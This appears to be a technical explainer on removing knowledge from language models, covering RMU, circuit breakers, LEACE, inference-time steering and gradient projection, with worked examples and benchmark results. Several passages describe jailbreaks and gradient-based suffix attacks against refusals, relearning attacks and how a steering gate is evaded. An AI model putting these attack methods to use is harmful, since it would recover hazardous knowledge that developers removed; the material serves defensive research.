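# Removing knowledge from language models by editing activations and projecting conflicting gradients

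## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a language model?

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it loses chosen material and keeps the rest of what it learned. The material might be one person's medical history, a series of novels, or a working knowledge of virology. A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The chosen material cannot simply be deleted, because what the model learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and the same weights store many unrelated facts. An update that removes one fact therefore tends to damage others, which is the field's central difficulty. Two families of techniques try to limit this damage. One changes the model's internal activations on the unwanted text, and the other removes from each update the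 part that would harm knowledge worth keeping.

### Why remove knowledge, and why not retrain

Developers have legal and safety reasons to remove knowledge from a model. European data-protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer has 30 days to comply with each request. Authors have also sued OpenAI and Meta over copyrighted text. For safety, developers usually train models to refuse dangerous questions, but a cleverly built prompt (a jailbreak) can bypass a refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model without the hazardous knowledge is safer because it cannot reveal that knowledge when its refusals fail. Developers could in principle filter such material out of the training data beforehand, but *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that it often arrives through web-scale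 collection or through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) by third parties, and developers have limited control over either.

The ideal remedy is to delete the offending data and retrain from scratch on what remains. Training involves chance, so retraining could produce any of a distribution of models. Unlearning is exact if the edited models follow that same distribution, and approximate if their distribution is within a stated distance of it. This standard is demanding. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, consider a model that learned from unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. Besides failing to answer those particular problems, the edited model should lose any general skill that the solutions taught, unless a retrained model would have had that skill anyway.

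Retraining is seldom practical, since a full run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks and removal requests keep coming. Jha and Allouah (2026) also observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-duplicates support that behaviour. In their experiments, the choice of data determined both how well the suppression worked and what else it damaged. Hazardous expertise is even harder to specify, because no list of documents defines it and somebody has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove along with the weapons chemistry. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this is a different problem and should have a different name, but most researchers still call both "unlearning".

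### The combined objective

Nearly all the less compute-intensive methods start from two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set holds examples whose content the model is meant to lose, and the retain set holds examples that stand in for everything else. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, point out that the knowledge to be kept includes every fact outside the target, far more than any dataset covers. Researchers disagree about what to put in the retain set. Li and colleagues got better results with general encyclopedia text than with papers close to their biology forget set, which tended to reteach the unwanted material. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, match the two sets as closely as they can, so that the contrast isolates what is specific to the target.

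Each set supplies a loss, a number that training lowers. In the notation of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, the combined objective is

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta), \qquad \alpha \ge 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_f$ is the forget loss, $L_r$ is the retain loss and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts. Training minimises both. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each correct next token. The simplest forget loss is the same quantity on the forget set with its sign flipped, the average of $\log p$, so a lower value means that the unwanted text has become less probable. A training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight.

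With this forget loss, setting $\alpha = 0$ gives gradient ascent, so called because it increases the ordinary loss on the forget set. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives gradient difference, one of the baselines that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested in *TOFU*.

Gradient ascent on its own wrecks a model because its loss, $\log p$, has no lower bound. Cutting a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.09 lowers $\log p$ by about 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.0009 to 0.00009, even though the token was already very unlikely. The steps don't shrink either. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $1-p$, which falls to zero in ordinary training as $p$ approaches 1 but rises to its maximum in gradient ascent as $p$ approaches 0. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent makes the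 weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps. Their forget loss (NPO) multiplies each example's gradient by a factor that falls towards zero once the example has become much less probable than it was at the start, and the drift then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The damage can happen quickly. Lee and colleagues applied gradient ascent to a model that had learned a set of BBC news articles. The model's score for continuing the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 0, and its score on questions about them fell from 63.9 to 0. Its score on questions about other articles, which it was supposed to still know about, also fell from 55.2 to 0. The researchers stopped each run after the first pass through the forget set that took this last score below 55.0, the score of a model retrained without the forgotten articles, so the collapse took no more than one pass.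 The retrained model still scored 20.8 on continuing the forgotten articles and 33.1 on questions about them, because some words and answers can be guessed, so zero was the wrong target for those two scores.

Adding a retain loss helps, but on the same task the retained score still fell to 27.3, about half of what it had been. Zhang and colleagues found that, with NPO, raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and retention, while raising it further made forgetting worse again. They suspect that the retain loss protects grammar and sentence patterns, so the forget loss acts on the facts. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove knowledge of some invented authors, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and general world knowledge hardly at all.

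Changing $\alpha$ reduces one kind of failure but increases the other, so comparing two methods means little unless both do similar harm. Sondej and colleagues therefore set a disruption budget, stopping unlearning once the model's predictions on ordinary encyclopedia passages have moved a fixed distance from those of the original model.

### What a weight update is made of

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute a correction, which it adds back to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention carries information between tokens, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result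 by another matrix. An activation is the vector that a layer receives or produces for one token.

Take one of those matrices, $W$. For token $t$ it receives the activation $a_t$ and produces $h_t = W a_t$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. By the time it reaches $W$ it has already found the output gradient $g_t$, which records how the loss would change if each entry of $h_t$ changed slightly. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies input $j$ and feeds only output $i$, so its slope for this token is $g_{t,i}\,a_{t,j}$. Collecting these products into a matrix and adding up the tokens gives

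$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row. With the column $g = (3,-1)$ and the row $a = (1,2)$, the product is a matrix with rows $(3,6)$ and $(-1,-2)$.

If a training step of size $\eta$ subtracts this matrix, the output for another token with activation $b$ changes by $-\eta\,(a\cdot b)\,g$, where $a\cdot b$ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add). For $b=(2,-1)$ the inner product is $2-2=0$, so the output doesn't change. For $b=(2,1)$ it is 4, and the output shifts by $\eta\,(-12,4)$. Within a single layer, then, an edit disturbs other text to the extent that the activations of that text overlap with those of the unwanted text. One can try to reduce the harm by modifying the activations, the output gradients, or the finished weight gradient.

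### Projection and principal components

Orthogonal projection removes from a vector its component along a given direction. Picture an arrow on a sheet of paper that runs 3 units across and 4 up. Take away everything horizontal and what remains is an arrow pointing straight up, 4 units long. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the rule is

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u)\,u.$$

The result is the vector perpendicular to $u$ that is closest to the original. Its length is 4 units, down from 5. To protect a whole subspace, one subtracts the component along each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. In unlearning, $v$ may be a forget gradient and $u$ a direction in which movement would harm the model's performance on retained text. If the forget and retain gradients conflict (their inner product is negative), removing the component along $u$ gives up some forgetting to preserve that performance.

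Principal components are one way to choose the directions. If a set of dots forms a long thin cloud that slopes up to the right, the first principal component runs along the cloud, where the dots vary most, and the second runs across it at a right angle. For example, the dots $(2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$ have a variance of 4 along the upward diagonal and 0.25 across it, so the first component accounts for 94% of the total. Projecting it out moves the two outer dots to the centre and leaves the two inner ones where they were. The same computation works for thousands of activations with thousands of entries each, where a modest number of components often accounts for much of the variance.

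### Refusal, suppression and removal

After unlearning, a model may no longer give the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, though it did before. It may have learned to decline the question, which is refusal. It may produce a wrong year or gibberish even though the right year can still be recovered from its weights, which we call suppression. Or the weights may no longer contain the information, which is removal.

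Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For an event that happened in 1948, successful removal means that nobody could tell from the edited weights whether the model came from our world or from one where the event happened in 1949 and the model learned that year instead. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ between the edited weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

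Asking a model a question directly shows whether it still gives the answer by default, but does little to distinguish refusal, suppression and removal. An explicit "I don't know" suggests refusal, but a wrong answer fits suppression and removal equally well. Rewording the question, asking it in another language or using a jailbreak is a stronger test. If any of these recovers the answer, the information was still in the model. Even if they all fail, an untried prompt might succeed. Deeb and Roger mention a model that withstood many automated attacks but not hand-written ones.

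Researchers disagree more about linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. Li and colleagues found that probes did barely better than chance on their edited models, and concluded that the edit had done more than mask the knowledge. Deeb and Roger reply that a probe can miss information that is in the weights but absent from the activations. They seem right, at least for methods such as RMU that work by disturbing activations on hazardous text, because those are the activations the probe uses.

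The relearning test measures how much of the removed knowledge returns when the edited model is trained further. Because further training might teach the facts again, Deeb and Roger randomly split the removed facts into two groups that give no clue to each other, then train on one group and test on the other. Any recovery in the untrained group must come from information that was still in the weights. They report a recovery rate, which is the edited model's accuracy on the test group after this training divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. As a check, they also trained a model that had never seen their invented birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on multiple-choice questions about the held-out ones.

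High recovery on this test shows that the method only hid the facts. Low recovery is weaker evidence of removal, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass without removing anything. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may only require making the information hard enough to reach, not removing it, though they think "hard enough" is difficult to measure. Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who has the weights, since it offers little protection if anyone can download and retrain the model.

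### The yardsticks

Four benchmarks recur in the experiments. Three come from papers already introduced, and the fourth from Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | How the model learned it | How forgetting is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Expertise relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Pretraining | Accuracy on four-choice questions |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | Pretraining | Word overlap with true answers, on plain and adversarial prompts |
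| TOFU | Biographies of invented authors | Fine-tuning | Similarity to a model that never saw them |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | Overlap with the original text and with true answers; signs that the text was in the training data |

Random guessing scores about 25% on WMDP, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about the same. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answer to avoid it. A broken model that picks letters at random would also score near 25%, so researchers report WMDP scores alongside scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, scored 65.5% on the WMDP biology questions and 58.5% on MMLU. RWKU checks for damage closer to the removed knowledge,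 using more than 11,000 questions about people and things related to its targets.

TOFU has 200 authors with 20 questions about each, and the task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For every question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. They then test statistically whether these ratios differ between the edited model and one never trained on the forgotten authors. The p-value is the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models.

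Extraction strength measures how well a model has memorised the wording of an answer. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines the score as $1-k/T$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, where $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must be given, along with the question, to complete the rest exactly. A ten-token answer scores 0.7 if the model needs the first three tokens. The score is 1 if the question alone is enough and 0 if no partial answer is. The measure is brittle because a model that gets every token right except the last scores 0, as *Learning What to Forget* (2026) shows.

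The column on how the model learned the material is important for interpreting results. TOFU and MUSE insert their facts by fine-tuning, so researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set, using little compute, and get a retrained model as the ideal comparison. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge from pretraining, the original training run, and offer no such reference. But inserted facts may be unusually easy to remove. In Deeb and Roger's relearning tests, models recovered facts from pretraining under all three methods tried, but mostly failed to recover inserted birthdays under two of them. The tests used only one set of inserted facts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Sondej and colleagues left TOFU and MUSE out of their experiments because of this concern. A good result on TOFU or MUSE is evidence about forgetting something learned recently and briefly, and may not apply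 to knowledge that a model absorbed from thousands of documents.

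## How does changing internal activations make a model forget?

Gradient ascent and NPO apply the forget loss to the model's output probabilities for each next token. Other methods apply it to an activation partway through the network, so that training corrupts the information later layers use to compute an answer. These methods began with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark.

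### Pushing activations towards a random vector

RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. Before training, the researchers choose a layer and draw a random vector $u$. They pick each entry uniformly between 0 and 1, scale the vector to length 1 and keep it fixed from then on. Let $h_t$ be the activation that the edited model produces at the chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_t^0$ the frozen model's activation for the same token. The two losses are

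$$L_f = \operatorname*{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}} \lVert h_t - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad L_r = \operatorname*{mean}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}} \lVert h_t - h_t^0\rVert^2,$$

and training minimises $L_f + \alpha L_r$. The coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target. The forget loss drags every token of the unwanted text towards one arbitrary point, while the retain loss holds the tokens of ordinary text where they were.

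Suppose the target $c\,u$ is $(3,4)$ and the activation $h$ for a forget token is $(1,0)$. The forget loss is the squared distance between them, $4+16=20$. Its gradient with respect to the activation is $2(h-cu)=(-4,-8)$, and subtracting a quarter of that gradient moves the activation to $(2,2)$, where the loss is 5. If the same update moves a retain token's activation from $(2,1)$ to $(2.1,1.2)$, the retain loss is 0.05. Li and colleagues set the retain loss's weight $\alpha$ to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, so this change adds 60 to the total loss.

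This output gradient doesn't depend on anything after the chosen layer, so the computation can stop there. Li and colleagues train only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it, which saves a lot of memory. They chose layer 7 and $c=6.5$ for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15 and $c=300$ for the larger Yi-34B. The forget set contained biology papers and passages about offensive computer security. It excluded the benchmark questions because the aim was to remove knowledge of a whole field using a limited sample of it.

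The direction of the target mattered little. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. In further tests, the researchers found that the benefit came from increasing the length of the activation vectors, so they replaced the novice direction with a random one and lost no performance. In Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text grew abruptly after about 200 updates.

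The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. Published starting scores for Zephyr-7B vary by a point or two.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
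| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a large advance on the measures in the first three columns. After SCRUB, the baseline that removed the most biology knowledge, Zephyr-7B still answered 43.8% of the biology questions correctly, and it lost seven points on MMLU and most of its ability to hold a conversation. The results in the last two columns are much worse. Accuracy on introductory virology fell to about chance in two of the three models, which the average over all MMLU subjects hides. The drop probably occurred because textbook virology produces activations much like those of research virology, so the same update also pushes them towards the random target.

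### Why a random target lowers confidence

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analysed what happens after the chosen layer. They assume that RMU has succeeded, so that the activation for every forget token equals $cu+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers together, and $U$ for the matrix that turns the last activation into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores are then approximately

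$$U g(cu) + U J \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of $g$ at $cu$. The first term is the same for every forget text, and the second is noise, so nothing in the scores depends on the question. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes unsure of its answers and produces errors or nonsense.

The evidence for low confidence comes from measurements, since the algebra alone doesn't rule out $U g(cu)$ strongly favouring one token. The researchers gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest raw score at each of the first 30 tokens it generated. After RMU, these scores clustered around lower values than in the original model.

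*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of information. If a question about someone's mother and a question about their father lead to the same activation, the later layers must respond to both in the same way. The paper proves that a small RMU forget loss guarantees a weak statistical dependence between the activation and the next token. But the dependence can be weak even when the loss is large, because activations can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the next token, so RMU destroys more than forgetting requires. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes RMU for perturbing every feature of the activation alike, including those also used for harmless text.

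The collapse may also explain RMU's resistance to jailbreaks. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that uses gradients to find a prompt suffix. It made the original Yi-34B answer within 50 steps, but the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues point out that if the activation stays near $cu$ whatever the prompt, the attacker's gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the knowledge has gone, since an attack that doesn't need gradients might still succeed. Li and colleagues also tried only one prompt from each field.

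### The choice of layer and coefficient

A larger $c$ aligns the activations more closely with $u$ and lowers WMDP accuracy faster, but it also lowers MMLU accuracy. The right value depends on the layer. Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU to each layer of Zephyr-7B from the third to the last. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 on.

The length of the activations explains the difference. In the early layers, activations on forget text start out shorter than 6.5 and grow towards that length during training. In later layers they are already longer than 6.5 and hardly change. Long vectors could also shrink under the formula, so this pattern, seen after 500 updates with a heavy retain weight, need not hold in other settings. Dang and colleagues also found that later layers are less sensitive to added noise, which suggests that an edit there needs a larger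 disturbance to have the same effect.

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed length $c$ with a multiple of the original activation's length:

$$L_f = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{forget}} \bigl\lVert h(x) - \beta\,\lVert h^0(x)\rVert\,u \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $h(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of $x$. With $\beta=5$, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and one of length 40 gets a target of 200. From layer 11 onwards, the adaptive version's average accuracy on the biology questions was 15.6 points lower than ordinary RMU's. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the adaptive version lowered biology accuracy from 28.8% to 23.7%, but MMLU also fell, from 56.8% to 55.0%. So the change mostly makes the method easier to tune. Someone still has to choose $\beta$ by trial and error, but no longer a separate $c$ for every layer.

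The best layer isn't settled. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared layers 11, 22 and 33 and recommends layer 22. It found that layer 33 was unstable and that the results were sensitive to $c$.

### Turning activations to a right angle

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, make each activation useless by pushing it until it is perpendicular to its original direction, rather than toward a random target. They wanted to stop a model partway through a harmful response rather than make it forget particular facts. The forget set therefore holds harmful responses, often with the request removed so that the model's refusal training doesn't interfere. The retain set holds ordinary conversations and, for models already trained to refuse, examples of refusals.

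The forget loss uses cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by both their lengths:

$$L_f = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h^0}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h^0\rVert}\right).$$

If the original activation is $(3,4)$ and the current one is $(4,3)$, their cosine similarity is $24/25=0.96$. At $(-4,3)$ the similarity is zero, and the loss stops pushing the activation further away. Without the clipping at zero, training would continue towards $(-3,-4)$, the original vector with its signs reversed, which carries the same information. The loss doesn't depend on length, so it is the same at $(-40,30)$ as at $(-4,3)$. In practice the activations often became much longer anyway, as they do under RMU.

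The retain loss is the distance between the edited and original activations on retained text. Over $T$ steps, the weight on the forget loss falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$ while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$. Training therefore starts by disrupting the harmful responses and gradually puts more weight on limiting the damage.

Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in this setting, but it failed to converge. They used layers 10 and 20, where the findings on Adaptive RMU suggest the fixed target vector may have been too short. Using a new random vector as the target at every step worked if all its entries were positive. The cosine loss was more stable than either and doesn't require a target length.

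Across ten test conditions, nearly all of them jailbreak attacks, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B. Scores on a standard set of general-ability benchmarks changed by half a point or less, but Llama-3-8B refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%. These results measure behaviour and don't show whether the underlying facts remain in the model. They may remain, because the edit could rearrange information without destroying it. An activation with 4,096 entries has 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to it, and the loss doesn't force different tokens into the same one. A related technique, CIR, applies its forget loss to the outputs of the MLPs.

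### Erasing a concept by projection

RMU and circuit breakers work by training the weights. For a concept with labels, such as grammatical gender, one can instead compute a projection and apply it directly to the activations.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for removing a concept from a model's activations, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations, projects out the direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until the new classifier does no better than chance. Each round removes another direction, and together the rounds can remove far more than is needed to erase the concept.

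Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repetition with a formula in *LEACE*. They proved that a linear classifier can't improve on a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. (The standard of comparison is a convex loss, such as the log loss normally used in training.) To erase the concept, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. Among all the maps of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a vector" that achieve this, LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance:

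$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ is an orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the rescaled activations correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Erasing a concept with two values removes one direction. For example, suppose one class has the activations $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ and the other has $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, and setting it to zero leaves both classes with $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$.

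The proof covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one class consists of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the other of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both classes already average $(0,0)$, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression can do no better than give each class a probability of 50%. But multiplying the two entries gives 1 for the first class and $-1$ for the second, so the product always identifies the class. A language model's later layers are nonlinear and could in principle do something similar. The guarantee also applies only to text distributed like the text used to compute the averages.

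LEACE's need for labels is probably the greater obstacle to using it for unlearning. Belrose and colleagues erased gender and parts of speech, which have a few well-defined values, but virology consists of thousands of separate facts. Labelling passages as "virology" or "other" would let LEACE erase a linear signal of the topic, but the facts could remain in the model.

Projection can also be part of the training loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) modifies RMU by removing the activation's top principal components before measuring its distance from the target, arguing that changes along those components are easy to reverse.

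### Steering a model without changing its weights

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a method that edits a model's activations while it is answering, without changing its weights. GUARD-IT first clusters the forget documents by topic. It then runs them through the model and stores each cluster's average activation at one early layer, along with the average for the retain set, $r$.

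When a question arrives, a small separate text encoder compares it with each cluster. If none is similar enough, the model runs as usual. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the stored activations of the matching clusters into a vector $p$ and removes the part that lies along $r$:

$$v = p - \frac{p\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r .$$

The method turns the current activation away from the forget direction by rescaling $v$ to a typical activation length, subtracting a fraction of it from the activation, and restoring the activation's original length. For example, if $r=(5,0)$, $p=(3,4)$ and the typical length is 5, the part of $p$ perpendicular to $r$ is $v=(0,4)$, which rescales to $(0,5)$. Subtracting a fifth of that from an activation of $(3,4)$ gives $(3,3)$, and restoring the length to 5 gives about $(3.5,3.5)$.

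Making the vector perpendicular to the retain direction is a modest improvement over the usual alternative, the difference of means, $p-r$. In the example, $p-r$ is $(-2,4)$, which still has a component along the retain direction. Turani and colleagues compared the two vectors over a range of steering strengths and found almost identical forgetting and performance on retained material. At high strengths, however, the difference of means made the smaller models' answers degenerate into gibberish sooner.

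The gate that decides when to steer matters far more. When the researchers removed both the gate and the clustering and applied one vector to every question, the utility score fell from 0.60 to 0 for a one-billion-weight Llama model and from 0.67 to 0.52 for a three-billion-weight model. But the gate alone isn't enough. When the gate triggered an instruction to refuse instead of steering, the forgetting score was 0.13, compared with 0.68 with steering. That score depends on the probability of the true answer, which the instruction leaves mostly unchanged.

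The steered models did not differ significantly from retrained ones when forgetting two TOFU authors ($p=0.77$ and $0.92$ for the two smaller Llama models), but they did when forgetting ten ($p<0.005$ for both). GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.9% to 58.1%. Both results were slightly better than RMU's.

Editing activations this way requires no training for a new removal request, and an operator can reverse a removal by deleting a vector. In a test with ten successive requests, GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and utility stayed constant, while half of the 16 runs with weight-editing methods ended with a score of zero. Rounding the weights to save memory can partly undo a trained edit, but it is less of a problem for GUARD-IT because the stored vectors come from the rounded model.

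GUARD-IT is designed to suppress knowledge, in the sense defined earlier, which has the disadvantage of leaving all of it in the weights. Anyone who has the weights has the original model. Users without them can still get past the gate if it fails to recognise a question. The gate recognised 86% of plain questions about the forgotten authors, and 74% when the researchers wrapped them in jailbreak prompts. The method therefore suits a company that serves a model from its own computers, but a developer who releases the weights has to change them to remove the knowledge.

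### Why a weighted sum is not enough

Changing the weights brings back the problem of collateral damage. RMU and circuit breakers both add a forget loss and a retain loss, and both losses act on the same weights. If the forget and retain gradients are $g_f$ and $g_r$, a small step of size $\eta$ against their weighted sum changes the two losses by about

$$\Delta L_f = -\eta\,(\lVert g_f\rVert^2 + \alpha\, g_f\cdot g_r), \qquad \Delta L_r = -\eta\,(g_f\cdot g_r + \alpha\lVert g_r\rVert^2).$$

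When the gradients conflict, $g_f\cdot g_r$ is negative, which works against both forgetting and retention. Take $g_f=(4,0)$ and $g_r=(-1,1)$, whose inner product is $-4$. With $\alpha=1$, the retain loss rises by $2\eta$. With $\alpha=10$, the forget loss rises by $24\eta$, so the step undoes some of the forgetting. Both losses fall only if $\alpha$ is between 2 and 4. If the retain gradient later becomes ten times as long, that range moves to between 0.2 and 0.4, so any value that worked before is now too large. The schedule used for circuit breakers changes the loss weights over time, but based on the step count, not the gradients.

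When RMU training starts, the edited and frozen models are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero. The first update is therefore driven only by the forget loss, however large $\alpha$ is, and the retain loss can only respond to damage after it occurs. It also responds only to damage on the retain set, which for Li and colleagues was general encyclopedia text. When they used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the targeted subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they meant to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

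Other measurements also suggest that forgetting and retention conflict. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* used gradients to estimate how RMU's updates affect forgotten and retained material, and found the two effects quite similar in size and timing, much as in gradient ascent. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set in a question about retained material can be enough to make a model edited this way misbehave. Tuning $\alpha$ more carefully wouldn't remove the conflict, which is why methods such as FALCON combine an activation loss with gradient projection.

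## What does projecting a conflicting gradient do?

With projection, the training program compares the forget and retain gradients before each weight update. If the forgetting step would raise the retain loss, the program removes the part of the step that would do so. This lets training adapt when the two gradients begin to conflict, which a fixed loss weight can't do.

### The rule and an example

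When the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$ conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, a small step against $g_f$ raises the retain loss. The rule then subtracts from the forget gradient its component along the retain gradient:

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, the forget gradient stays as it is.

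Suppose the retain gradient is $g_r=(2,0)$, the forget gradient is $g_f=(-1,2)$, and the step size is 0.1. Their inner product is $-2$, so the gradients conflict. Without projection, the step moves the weights by $(0.1,-0.2)$, which raises the retain loss by about 0.2 and lowers the forget loss by about 0.5. Projection subtracts the component of $g_f$ along $g_r$, which is the inner product divided by the squared length of $g_r$, times $g_r$, or $(-2/4)\times(2,0)=(-1,0)$. This leaves $(0,2)$, so the step becomes $(0,-0.2)$. To first order (treating both losses as linear over the step), the retain loss doesn't change and the forget loss falls by about 0.4, a fifth less than without projection.

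Subtracting a negative multiple of $g_r$ means adding a positive one. Projection therefore takes the same step as the weighted sum $L_f+\alpha L_r$ with

$$\alpha = -\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2},$$

recomputed every time. With the earlier gradients $g_f=(4,0)$ and $g_r=(-1,1)$, both losses fell only if $\alpha$ was between 2 and 4. Projection sets $\alpha$ to 2, the smallest weight at which the retain loss doesn't rise. If the retain gradient becomes ten times as long, projection sets $\alpha$ to 0.2.

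Some papers compute $g_f$ from the ordinary training loss on the forget set and update the model to increase that loss. A positive inner product, rather than a negative one, then marks a conflict, but the projection formula stays the same.

### From learning new tasks to forgetting old text

Researchers first used the rule for the opposite purpose, to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which keeps a few examples from each earlier task and requires that no update raise the loss on any task's examples. GEM checks the inner product of the new gradient with each earlier task's gradient. If any is negative, it replaces the new gradient with the closest one that satisfies all the constraints, by solving a small optimisation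 problem with one variable per earlier task. On 20 tasks of recognising digits rotated by different angles, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86%, against 53% for the same network without protection.

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) introduces A-GEM, which protects only the average loss over the stored examples. This leaves one constraint, so the optimisation problem reduces to the projection formula above. Training becomes much faster, but an update can now harm one earlier task if the others gain enough to make up for it.

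Orthogonal gradient descent protects the network's outputs instead of its losses. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, point out that once a network has learned an example well, the loss gradient for that example is close to zero and carries little information about what to protect. They instead store the gradients of the network's scores for the correct answers and make every new gradient perpendicular to them. After five tasks, accuracy on the first task was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for unprotected training.

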